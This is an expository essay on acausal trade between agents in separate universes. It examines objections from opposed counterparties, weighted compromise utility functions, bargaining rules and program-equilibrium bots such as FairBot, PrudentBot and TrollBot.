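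owencb suggested that differences in how readily people imagine such reversals might explain why they feel less obliged to strangers than to neighbours. It is easier to imagine changing places with someone in one's own community than with someone from a very different one, and one expects the other party to find it easier too. One can therefore be more confident that the trade will go through. If social changes made different reversals come to mind, people should start helping different people. The post calls this something like a testable prediction, but doesn't work out a test.

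A reader, gjm, asked what it would mean for a slave owner in the early nineteenth-century United States to imagine changing places with a slave, since the institutions that made one person an owner and the other a slave were so particular that the two could hardly have swapped without becoming entirely different people. owencb agreed that the reversal was underspecified, but answered that partners who are hard to imagine would count for less, so a trade with them would need to offer a larger reward relative to the sacrifice. owencb added that the slave might also hold power over the owner in some situation other than slavery.

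This applies the weighting reply to an ordinary moral question, with the ugly result that the people least likely ever to change places with you get the least help. Still, the post offered the theory as a possible origin of moral habits, and someone can accept that theory while disliking some of the habits.

The first answer to Lumifer's objection about figments concerns c, and the second concerns r. If the other Ben is a real person elsewhere in a large multiverse, as the first answer proposed, c is above zero and he belongs in the sum. When Lumifer pressed further, owencb added that it is very hard to judge how likely different worlds are, or how likely their inhabitants are to think of ours, and that an obvious reversal gives both sides an easy way to reason about the same small set of worlds. This is a reasonable point about r, because two people who can't communicate are more likely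 to settle on the same arrangement if it is the first one that occurs to each of them. It doesn't raise c, because being easy to think about doesn't make those worlds more numerous.

A reader called Bobertron explained how the second answer, in which the imagined counterparty stands in for real people, might work. The Ben whom Ann helps is real, while the Ben who helps her in return exists only in her head. If Ann later gets into trouble, she benefits because the real Ben will be similar enough to the imagined one to help her. The better she knows him, the more likely this is. Lumifer called this a remarkably convoluted way to describe helping a member of one's own group, which seems fair for this version of the proposal. All the expected value comes from a real neighbour whom Ann can observe, and the imagined Ben adds nothing to it.

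Ann's case does support the defender's view that opposed counterparties can have unequal weights. She could also imagine a perverse Ben, who would rescue her from a flood only if she had not helped him with his. This opposed counterparty is no harder to describe than the ordinary Ben, but Ann has lived next door to Ben for twenty years and can easily judge the perverse version less likely. Her knowledge of Ben, and of people in general, makes the weights unequal, and she has no comparable knowledge about B and C.

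Even knowing a counterparty well might not be enough. In the same discussion, a reader, kokotajlod, asked what would enforce such a deal. Two AI systems might simulate each other and see that each had modified itself to keep the agreement, but kokotajlod doubted that a human could do the same. If that is right, r may be close to zero for human traders even when they have excellent reasons to believe their partners exist.

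### The same sum for a universe of strangers

Treutlein sets out how to do this sum when there are a great many agents and nobody knows what any particular one wants. The model has n players, each a civilisation in its own unreachable universe. Each player has a type, which fixes its values and what it can do. Players know their own type but not the types of others. They all start with the same prior probabilities over types, and each updates on its own type. This gives p(t′ | t), the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′.

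Two assumptions simplify the mathematics. The first is that a player's payoff is the sum of the separate contributions of all the players. This holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness in the multiverse, but not for someone who cares about average happiness. The second is that only a player's type matters, not which universe it lives in.

Let α be a plan that gives every type something to do, and let u(t′, t, α) be what one player of type t′ contributes to one player of type t under that plan. A player of type t can then expect

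EU(t, α) = u(t, t, α) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t, α),

where the sum covers every type t′, including t itself. The first term is what the player does for itself at home, and the rest is what it can expect from everybody else.

Now let α be the plan under which all players serve only their own values, and let β be a compromise under which they also help one another. Type t does at least as well from the compromise if EU(t, β) − EU(t, α) is zero or more. If n is very large, the difference in the first term is tiny beside the difference in the sum, so one can ignore it and divide what remains by n − 1. Moving the part that concerns players of one's own type to the right-hand side leaves

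Σ p(t′ | t) × [u(t′, t, β) − u(t′, t, α)] ≥ p(t | t) × [u(t, t, α) − u(t, t, β)],

where the sum now covers only the types other than t. The left side is what one gains because players of other types have become more helpful. The right side is what one loses because players of one's own type now spend some of their effort on others. Treutlein's summary prints the difference on the left the other way round, but this must be a slip, since it would make trade attractive when other types become *less* helpful. A formal result later in the same work has the gains and losses in the right order.

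One's own sacrifice is included, but it does not appear separately because it is one among an enormous number. Someone who compromises should expect all the other players of the same type to compromise too, and the real loss from the deal is what they stop contributing.

For example, suppose the compromise makes each player of another type contribute 2 units more to you, and each player of your own type 1 unit less. If you think 40% of players are of other types, you expect to gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per player, so the deal is worth making. If you think only 30% are, you expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.7, so it isn't. The deal breaks even when one-third of players are of other types.

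So far, everyone has switched from α to β together, which amounts to giving every player an r of 1. Treutlein also considers a version in which only some players of each type make choices correlated with one's own. An independent player is as likely to take any given action whether or not one cooperates, so it adds the same amount to the expected value of both acts and cancels out when they are compared. Like D, it doesn't affect the decision, however generous it may be. Each correlated player contributes the probability that a player is of that kind, times the difference one's own act makes to the probability of its action, times the value of that action. Added up over all types and actions, this is c × r × v again.

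If 99% of players of *every* type are independent, gains and losses shrink by the same factor. In the example with 40%, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.008 and the loss from 0.6 to 0.006, so in a large enough universe the deal is still worth making. The deal can fail if the doubt is uneven across types. Treutlein notes that a player might readily believe that those who share its values also share its way of reasoning, but be sceptical about everyone else. If half the players of your own type are correlated with you, but only a tenth of the others are, the gain is 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.08 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so the deal loses far more than it gains.

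The model can also accommodate opposed counterparties. Treutlein remarks that cooperators might think some other players *more* likely to be uncooperative if they themselves cooperate, which corresponds to a negative r, like C's. The model leaves such players out to keep the analysis simple, though Treutlein admits that treating them as independent isn't entirely realistic. They could easily be added to the sum with a minus sign, weighted by their probability, but no theorem in the model implies that they are rare.

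The dilution objection, that there are too many possible agents for any one of them to matter, also threatens the step in which one's own sacrifice dropped out. That step depends on there being many players of each type. If there are as many types as players, as there would be if every civilisation wanted something different, one can expect only about one player of any given other type to exist. One's own sacrifice is then again about as large as any one type's contribution. Treutlein raises this possibility and thinks the situation might then resemble a game with only a few players.

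### How quickly the gains shrink

Even without an opposed counterparty, a low credence reduces a trade's value, possibly much faster than one would expect. Treutlein considers a case with two types of player. Each player has one unit of resources to divide between its own goals and the other type's. Putting x units into a goal achieves √x, so returns diminish. Each player believes that any other player is of the other type with probability q and of its own type with probability 1 − q.

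Without trade, a player benefits only from others of its own type and gets 1 − q, counting per player. Suppose instead that everyone gives a share s to the other type. A player then gets

(1 − q) × √(1 − s) + q × √s.

The best share to give is s = q² / ((1 − q)² + q²), which makes the total √((1 − q)² + q²). If q is 0.5, each player gives half and gets 0.707 instead of 0.5, a gain of 41%. If q is 0.1, each gets 0.9055 instead of 0.9, a gain of 0.6%. If q is 0.01, the gain is 0.005%. Reducing the credence q from 0.5 to 0.01, a factor of 50, makes the gain about 8,000 times smaller.

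Treutlein follows Stuart Armstrong in calling this a "double decrease". When q is small, the other type is less likely to be there, so one can expect less from it. The other type has the same doubts, so it also gives less. In the square-root case, the best share to give is about q², which is worth about q to the player who receives it. A player receives such a gift with probability q, so its expected benefit is about q². What players of its own type give away offsets about half of that, leaving a gain of roughly q²/2.

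The square of q, however, comes from the assumption about returns. Treutlein compares this with logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. Half a billion units is then worth about 97% as much as a billion, so players with a billion units can serve two goals almost as well as one. Putting numbers into Treutlein's formulas for the two cases gives the following.

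| Credence in the other type | Share given, square-root returns | Gain | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain with a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.7% |

With logarithmic returns, the best share to give the other type is q, the probability a player assigns to another player being of that type. At q = 1%, a player with a billion units gives ten million, which do most of the good that a billion would. The gift therefore loses little of its value as q falls, and the expected gain falls roughly in proportion to q, not q squared. This depends on having a lot to divide. With 100 units in all, the gain at q = 0.1 is only 3.3%, and the players don't trade at all once the other type's share would fall below one unit.

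Which of these cases is more realistic depends on what the agents want, which is hard to know about strangers. But the double decrease makes it look suspicious that B's prize in the running example was 10,000 units however unlikely B thought *we* were. A counterparty that follows the same rule as we do, and gives us a credence of 0.001, would offer much less than it would to a partner it was sure of, so it has no reason to be as generous as people assume when they invent counterparties. With square-root returns, a credence of 0.001 on each side leaves a gain of about 0.00005%. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain is about 0.06%.

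On the other hand, the gains in the table never quite reach zero, because an agent that has been putting everything into its own goals loses almost nothing by moving the last and least useful bit elsewhere. Robin Hanson, whom Treutlein credits with the idea, called this "marginal charity". But X is all-or-nothing and requires giving up a whole unit, so a low credence can make it not worth doing, where it would only make an adjustable trade smaller.

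Disagreement about how common each type is reduces the gains from trade more than rarity alone does. In both of these cases, each type thought its own kind more common than the other type did. Treutlein also considers two types who agree that three-quarters of all players are of the first type and a quarter are of the second, again with square-root returns. Without trade, the two types get 0.75 and 0.25. With a compromise weighted by how common they are, they get about 0.92 and 0.39. Both gains are much larger than the 5.4% gain when each type gave the other a credence of 0.25.

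A defender shouldn't be too discouraged if agents like B would be rare. It matters more whether B would think agents like us are so much rarer than agents like itself that it would hardly bother to trade with us.

### What one would have to know

One can act on the reply without knowing exactly how likely B and C are. With the original prizes and responsiveness, X is worth doing whenever the credence in B exceeds the credence in C by more than 0.0002. But rough estimates may not show whether it does. If one can say only that the credence in B lies between 0.0005 and 0.002, and the credence in C between 0.0002 and 0.001, X could be worth anything from 2.5 − 5 − 1 = −3.5 to 10 − 1 − 1 = 8.

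To argue that a possible opposed agent, C, cancels out B, a critic needs a reason to think that C is nearly as likely as B, about as responsive, and able to deliver about as much. The defender needs a reason to think otherwise, and can't get it from the formula, which gives the same kind of answer for any numbers. The players in Treutlein's model have such numbers because the model assumes a shared prior. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption might reduce the gains further or break the analysis altogether.

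Aram Ebtekar asked for those numbers in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* (2025) and doubted that they exist. In the discussion, a reader suggested trading across the branches of the universe that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe. These branches share a past, so we know something about who might live in them. Ebtekar agreed that the objection is considerably weaker when the probabilities come from the physics of our own universe, but he still doubted that anyone could assign them to every imaginable universe.

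## The reply that one should serve a compromise among many values

Another reply to the critics is that a trader should ask what all the agents who cooperate on these terms would collectively want done with the resources at hand, rather than weigh offers one at a time. In the cancellation argument, a lone trader chooses between B, who wants X, and C, who wants the opposite. On this reply, the trader should consider both of those wishes along with B's and C's wishes about everything else.

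### From separate deals to a single sum

Oesterheld starts from a case in which all the cooperators are in the same position and choose alike. Each can produce g units of value for itself, or h units for each of k cooperators picked at random. Each gets g if they all look after themselves, and an average of k × h if they all help others, since each is then helped k times on average. Helping is therefore better whenever k × h is more than g. With k = 1, an agent should pass up 10 units for its own values to produce 11 for a stranger's.

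Real cooperators would differ in what they want and what they can do, so it is unclear what "choosing alike" would mean for them. Oesterheld's solution is for all of them to adopt the same goal, a compromise utility function. This is a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ is how much an outcome is worth to one cooperator, λ₁ is the weight that cooperator gets, and so on for the rest. The reason for using a sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the cooperators and the compromise all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum with no negative weights. The theorem leaves the weights open, and even permits a "compromise" that gives all the weight to oneself.

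Lopsided weights can be wasteful, though. Suppose two agents each count their own goals three times as heavily as the other's, and each gets a chance to give up 1 unit to produce 2 for the other. Both refuse, although each would have ended up 1 unit better off if both had accepted. Oesterheld suspected that every biased compromise is wasteful in this way, but had no proof.

Treutlein later proved it for a large class of cases. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Suppose that value in one universe adds to value in another. The outcome is then Pareto-optimal if all the agents maximise the same sum and that sum gives everyone some weight. It is not Pareto-optimal if two agents maximise different sums and all can shift resources smoothly between goals, because those two trade one goal for another at different rates and could both gain from a swap. When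 the options are all-or-nothing, like X, agents maximising slightly different sums can still choose the same acts and waste nothing.

These results concern what is best for a group. They give a single agent a reason to adopt the sum only if doing so is evidence that distant agents will adopt it too. Otherwise, the agent would be serving other agents' values and getting nothing in return.

### What happens to opposed preferences

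Suppose B values an apple in a certain spot at 1 and C values it at −1, while both value each library at 0.3. B can leave an apple there or build a library. C can take an apple away, which is worth 1 to C and −1 to B, or build a library. If both act on their strongest preference, each gains 1 from its own act and loses 1 from the other's, and ends with 0. If both build libraries, each gets 0.6 from the two libraries. Maximizing an equally weighted sum of their values also favors libraries, because an apple scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a library scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

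Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about charities that campaign for and against gun control. The two sides could agree to move offsetting amounts of their funds to a cause they both support, and neither would lose ground on guns.

A defender of this reply accepts that B and C cancel out over apples, but holds that something is left afterwards. The critic described B and C only by what they think of X, but agents capable of this kind of cooperation would presumably care about other things too, and might agree about some of them.

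A shared good also makes it less important to estimate the weights precisely. If agents like B have 60% of the total weight and agents like C have 40%, an apple scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still less than the library's 0.3. Apples win only if B's side has more than 65% of the weight, and keeping apples away wins only if C's side does. Anyone confident that neither side has more than 65% can build the library without estimating the split more closely. Someone considering a separate deal with B had to know whether the credence in B exceeded the credence in C by 0.0002.

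Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* puts the idea in terms of money. If you move $1 from something only you value to something that all correlated agents value, those agents do the same, and you get a lot more of the shared good for a small sacrifice. But Oesterheld points out that some agents may care only about things peculiar to themselves, and they would lose from a shift towards shared goods. Others may care about shared goods only after reaching a certain level of personal comfort.

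### Help that nobody has to return

A "donation ladder" illustrates Oesterheld's point that help can come from agents other than the ones you help. Each player on a long list can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. They all reason alike, and none knows their place on the list. The player you help comes after you and can never pay you back. But the player before you faces the same choice, so your giving is evidence that you will receive $5. By Oesterheld's formula for a simple two-player exchange, giving is worthwhile if it makes the other player's gift at least 40 percentage points more likely.

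So B no longer has to meet all the requirements for a deal at once. But somebody must still respond to our choice, and the ladder includes this requirement.

The arrangement can also break down if the players know their positions. The player at the top has nobody to receive from and so keeps the $2. The next player can work this out and does the same, and so on down the list. Oesterheld notes, however, that updateless players would go on giving.

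### A hundred value systems with nothing in common

Agents can gain from a compromise even if they share no goals. Take the square-root returns from Treutlein's model, where putting x units into a goal achieves √x. Suppose there are 100 equally common value systems, none opposed to another, and each agent has one unit of resources.

Without trade, one agent in 100 serves any given system and achieves √1 = 1 for it, an average of 0.01 per agent. If every agent instead divides its unit equally among the 100 systems, each achieves √0.01 = 0.1 for every system, ten times the average without trade.

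All of this gain comes from diminishing returns. If twice the resources always achieved twice as much, sharing would leave every system at 0.01. The square-root rule also assigns a high value to very small gifts. With a million systems, each would receive a millionth of a unit from every agent, and the rule implies that this would achieve a thousandth as much as a whole unit, but many real projects achieve nothing until they have a certain minimum.

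Now suppose each agent believes that half of all agents share its values and that the other half is split evenly among 100 other value systems. The best plan is then to keep 99% of one's resources and give each of the other systems about 0.01%. An agent who follows it expects √(0.5² + 100 × 0.005²) = 0.5025, compared with 0.5 without trade, a gain of only 0.5%.

As with two types, the damage comes from disagreement about which systems are common. If everyone agreed on which system had half the population, and weighted each system by its share, the popular system would go from 0.5 to 0.995 and each of the others from 0.005 to 0.00995, nearly doubling in both cases.

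### How common are one's own values?

It therefore matters a great deal whether agents have good reason to think their own values are especially common. Oesterheld discusses this question in replying to an objection much like the one from invented counterparties. The objection is that nobody will ever be sure enough how common any other value system is, so in practice agents should serve only their own.

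Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own value system is either. If maximising the compromise is the best way to serve our values across the multiverse, the objector has to claim that our own values are the only part of the compromise we know well enough to matter. That might be reasonable if everyone on Earth wanted the same things, but people want many different things, and other value systems are probably about as common here as yours. You have no reason to assume in advance that yours is more widespread elsewhere.

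Your own values are still slight evidence of what other agents value. Suppose you start by treating every possible mix of 100 value systems as equally likely. Finding that you hold one of them raises the probability that another agent shares it from 1% to 2/101, or just under 2%. If everyone reasons this way, the square-root model still gives each agent about five times what it would get alone. To raise the probability to a half, you would need to think that large groups of agents share the same values, so that one agent is a good guide to most of the others. My starting assumption about mixes is only a guess, and the critic with the triangles would reject it.

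Oesterheld's answer works against someone who would favour their own values by default. It is less effective against someone who doesn't know which other values to include in the compromise. That person could accept that their own values have no special claim to be common and still not know which values are common.

### Leaving the choice to someone who knows more

Oesterheld accepts that we know too little to say what the compromise implies for most specific questions, such as whether to legalise marijuana. There may still be things worth doing to serve the compromise.

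Some of these require no knowledge of anyone else's values, as long as later agents can learn them. We could study the question, spread the idea of cooperating in this way, or try to ensure that our better-informed successors, including artificial intelligences, cooperate. Others rely on the little we can guess about those values. For example, beings elsewhere probably care less than we do about the Bible or the United States, while many of them may care about satisfying the preferences of others.

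Leaving the choice to successors is a good answer to the puzzle about B and C. Suppose the compromise favours either X or its opposite, with equal probability, and that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing now has an expected value of 0. Saving the resources for successors who have a 20% chance of finding the answer and acting on it, and who otherwise do nothing, has an expected value of 0.2. So one act can be better than another even if we are completely ignorant today, provided that our successors might learn the answer.

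If no amount of study could reveal what distant agents want, saving resources for successors would be no better than guessing. The successors also have to remain willing to serve the compromise once they know what it requires.

### The acausal economy

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) also argues against dwelling on trades with particular partners. Critch thinks it is more efficient to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and produce that, because many civilisations will then reward you at the same time. A civilisation can work this out by reasoning about what others would conclude, without simulating each one in detail. Critch adds that civilisations have some influence over which norms they all accept, and can refuse to take part in trades they dislike.

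Critch thinks moral philosophy has been doing something similar for a long time. When people ask whether everyone who thought about a rule would support it, they are looking for rules that agents with very different aims could accept. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. For example, people should get consent before entering someone's home, and aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch suggests that such norms are widely acceptable because beings need boundaries to exist and function, but leaves most of the argument for another occasion.

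If Critch is right, at least some of the critic's pairs are badly matched. A civilisation that rewards trespassing is easy to describe, but it would have trouble finding others to support its norm.

Commenters were less sure. One thought that human moral philosophy probably reflects peculiarities of humans and of life on Earth, and that the wider economy might have norms we would never guess, such as a hatred of logarithmic spirals shared by most civilisations. Another pointed out that, without simulations, you can cooperate only with agents whose decisions are already linked to yours, which may be a fairly small group. A third expected powerful beings to be less interested in cooperating than weak ones, and concluded that their norms should count for more.

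If acausal trade works like an economy, that is also a reason to doubt the enormous prizes that people attribute to invented partners. *Universes can specialize* describes Alice, who would greatly value a particular QR code being placed somewhere in your universe. You can't charge her what it is worth to her, because others in your universe would undercut you until the price fell to the cost of making the code. By the same reasoning, B has no need to pay 10,000 units for an act that uses up 1 if many agents could perform it.

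### Setting the weights

Someone who wants to maximise the sum still has to choose the weights. Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't avoid this choice, because utility has no natural unit. In Oesterheld's cake example, a person who likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla has the utility function 4s + v, where s and v are the amounts of each. The function 400s + 100v describes the same tastes, but using it in the sum gives that person a hundred times as much influence.

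One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This penalises agents whose favourite outcome is hardly ever possible, because their utility stays close to 0 whatever anyone does. It can also leave rich agents worse off than if they had never cooperated, since a millionaire might spend half a fortune on a beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back. Oesterheld would rather choose weights that give everyone equal expected gains from the compromise, perhaps after adjusting for the resources each value system brings. A promising approach is to rescale the functions to have the same variance, meaning that they vary equally widely across the possible outcomes.

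Treutlein objects that this method can leave someone worse off. In Treutlein's example, one player can give up 1 unit to produce 3 for the other, who has nothing worthwhile to offer in return. This test is rather unfair, because no deal could have helped the first player. But the objection still holds in cases where a good deal exists. Suppose Ida can give up 2 units to produce 3 for Max, and Max can give up 1 to produce 1.5 for Ida. The sum of their utilities is highest when both help, which leaves Max 2 units better off and Ida 0.5 worse off. Equalising the variances gives the same result.

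Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. A rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains. Under this rule, Max always helps and Ida helps with about 54% probability, so Ida gains 0.42 and Max gains 0.63. Treutlein hopes that distant agents would settle on the same rule because it follows from simple and attractive principles, but lists justifying this hope as an open problem.

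People might also choose whichever rule suits them and assume that everyone else will do the same. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this "superrationalizing". Its example is a group whose favourite projects are popular with most cooperators. Members may decide that a rough idea of the compromise is good enough, since rough thinking leads people to popular projects. But agents with unusual values have no such reason to think roughly, so the group can't treat its own carelessness as evidence that those agents will be careless too.

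Uncertainty about the weights doesn't always matter. The library, for example, was the best choice over a wide range of weights. The weights matter most for acts that some cooperators like and others dislike, and X is defined as such an act.

### Who belongs in the sum?

Oesterheld would leave agents who don't cooperate in this way at all out of the compromise, because every cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude them. Any narrower rule is risky, since an agent who looks for excuses to exclude others has evidence that others are looking for excuses to exclude it.

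But cooperators can have good reasons to exclude someone. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 if they all serve only themselves. Two of them could get 5 each by cooperating as a pair. If all three cooperate under Nash's rule, the third player gets 5.67 despite being able to do little for the others, and the members of the pair get 4.33 each, which is less than they would get on their own.

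Whether exclusion is wise depends on what the players know. Someone equally likely to be any of the three can expect 4.78 if everyone is included and 4.33 if the pair splits off, so they have reason to favour including everyone. A player who already knows they belong to the pair does not.

Another of Oesterheld's examples raises the same issue about the weights. Two agents each get one push of a button on a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can use their push to get one portion for themselves or to give the other agent 1.2 portions. If a portion of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 unit, each agent expects 2.2 units from a plan to send all the cake to whoever prefers that flavour, compared with 1.5 if they both keep their own. But if the machine turns out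 to make vanilla, the strawberry-lover gets nothing under the plan and may want to renegotiate. Oesterheld concludes that agents should settle the weights before they learn such things, and stick to them.

An agent that disregards its luck in this way might also disregard the fact that it exists. It would then serve every value system that could have existed, in proportion to how likely each was beforehand. In a LessWrong post on such "pre-existence" deals, Armstrong argues against this. Suppose the predictor Omega tells you that there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in your place. If the two candidates could have negotiated beforehand, each might have promised to serve the other's values a little. But by the time you can make such a promise, you already exist, so you have nothing to gain from it.

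Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing could benefit you if you might be a simulation taking part in the negotiation, or if a large network of existing agents enforced the deal. And if modal realism is true, all possible worlds are real, so the other candidate exists somewhere and the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

A follower of UDT will say that present profit is the wrong test. Armstrong answers that an agent who refused the deal would never have a reason to regret it. Refusal is therefore a stable policy, but an updateless agent could still think it was the wrong one.

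Armstrong's restriction to value systems that exist helps defenders of the compromise. Every value system has a possible exact opposite, but that opposite need not actually exist.

### Can a sum of arbitrary preferences recommend anything?

Suppose the critic insists that for every cooperator with a utility function u there is another with −u and the same weight. The weighted sum is then zero whatever anyone does. Even your own values cancel, because some cooperator wants the exact opposite. But if everyone's gains add up to zero, no compromise can leave all the cooperators better off, so you have no reason to join one. You would then serve your own values rather than become indifferent to what you do, and by those values X is worth −1.

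For the values in the sum to cancel out, the critic needs nearly as many cooperators who actively dislike an outcome as cooperators who want it, on almost every question. Variety alone doesn't ensure this. The 100 value systems had nothing in common, yet they gained a great deal from cooperating, because an agent who wants more diamonds is seldom opposed by one who wants fewer. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish the balance either, because it implies nothing about how many agents have each goal.

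A critic can fall back on the claim that there are too many possible agents for anyone to discover what the sum contains. *Universes can specialize* gives a more hopeful account, in which technologically mature civilisations simulate other universes, learn what the inhabitants value, and then produce whatever their own universe is best suited to making.

The main obstacle to working out the compromise may be deciding which cooperators to sample, rather than how many there are. A pollster can estimate the opinions of 300 million voters from a random sample of about a thousand, and a larger electorate would hardly change the sample size needed. Similarly, a civilisation could learn a lot about the compromise by simulating a modest number of cooperators, as long as it picked them in proportion to how common or powerful they are. But unlike a pollster, who has a list of voters to draw from, the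 civilisation has to decide which kinds of universe to sample and how often. A critic who doubts that universes have objective weights will doubt that there is a correct way to do this.

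## Counterparties that reward opposite behaviour in games between programs

Nobody can inspect B or C, so arguments about them soon become arguments about what such agents would be like. Game theorists study games in which every agent is a short computer program that can read its opponent's code, so this problem doesn't arise.

Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each can defect, taking $1 for itself, or cooperate, giving the other $3. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Before choosing, each program receives the other's source code.

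### How FairBot cooperates with itself

The simplest programs ignore their opponent's code. DefectBot always defects, and CooperateBot always cooperates. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $3. A player who submitted anything else instead would get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. But in a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space in one player's code would make both programs defect.

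Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for programs that could cooperate without being copies of each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. FairBot searches for a proof instead of running its opponent's code because two programs that ran each other's code would go on simulating each other forever.

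When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection also looks possible, but Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate using Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.

The argument for two FairBots runs as follows.

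1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and a proof that the second does.
3. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other and therefore cooperates. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 rely only on the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove their conclusion.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove P.
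6. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The same argument doesn't work for defection. A FairBot defects because it has failed to find a proof that the other will cooperate, not because it has found a proof that the other will defect.

Löb's theorem can seem to prove P from too little. It assumes only that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true," and concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove P. The proof uses a sentence L that states "if L has a proof, then P is true." If L has a proof, Peano arithmetic can also prove that L has one, and combining the two gives a proof of P. Together with the assumption, this lets Peano arithmetic prove that if L has a proof, P is true. This is what L states, so L has a proof, and P follows.

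A FairBot that searched every possible proof might never finish, but one that only checks proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Two FairBots can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot also cooperates with a program that doesn't look for proofs. This program cooperates immediately with a small fixed probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. The chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

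Access to the code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A player who knows the other has submitted DefectBot can't do better than defect.

Followers of causal decision theory can use these programs too. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that the programs read each other's code, so they influence each other causally. But two agents who could deduce each other's code without contact would face the same game. The counterparty's existence and its response to one's choice are therefore assumptions of the model, and the main remaining difficulty is conflicting rewards.

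### PrudentBot and TrollBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets $3, when defecting would have got it $4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw. They compare it to going out with a cold and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and takes the $4. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests.

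The second test requires a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for the second test.

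DefectBot is needed because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so a program whose choice depended only on how opponents treat it couldn't distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues call a program a "modal agent" if its choice depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. They show that a modal agent that doesn't use these simpler programs must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot.

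However, a program can reward opponents either for cooperating with DefectBot or for defecting against it. TrollBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. TrollBot's choice doesn't depend on how the opponent treats TrollBot.

PrudentBot and TrollBot are opposed counterparties, like B and C, and X is cooperating with DefectBot. A program gets $3 from PrudentBot only if it cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. It gets $4 from TrollBot only if it cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot. No program can both cooperate with DefectBot and defect against it, so no program does best against every opponent.

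A quicker proof is to write, for any given program, an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. This seems like cheating, because the opponent punishes a program for what it is instead of what it does. TrollBot is a more serious problem because it judges only behaviour, and it is far from unique. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Swapping the first two agents in this result gives a fourth that defects against the first and cooperates with the second. So within this class of programs, the critic's claim that every counterparty has a possible opposite, which rewards the opposite behaviour, is close to a theorem.

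### What to submit to a mixed population

Now suppose you have to submit one program without knowing which opponent it will meet. A fraction w of the possible opponents are PrudentBots and the rest are TrollBots. You could submit PrudentBot itself, which defects against DefectBot, or a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everyone else. No other program does better than both.

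| Policy towards DefectBot | Payoff from a PrudentBot | Payoff from a TrollBot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | $3 | $1 | 1 + 2w |
| Cooperate | $1 | $4 | 4 − 3w |

If w is the share of opponents that are PrudentBots, a policy of defecting against DefectBot earns an average of 1 + 2w dollars and the alternative earns 4 − 3w. Defecting is therefore the better policy when w is above 0.6. If 90% of opponents are PrudentBots, defecting earns $2.80 on average and the alternative earns $1.30. If only 30% are PrudentBots, defecting earns $1.60 and the alternative earns $3.10.

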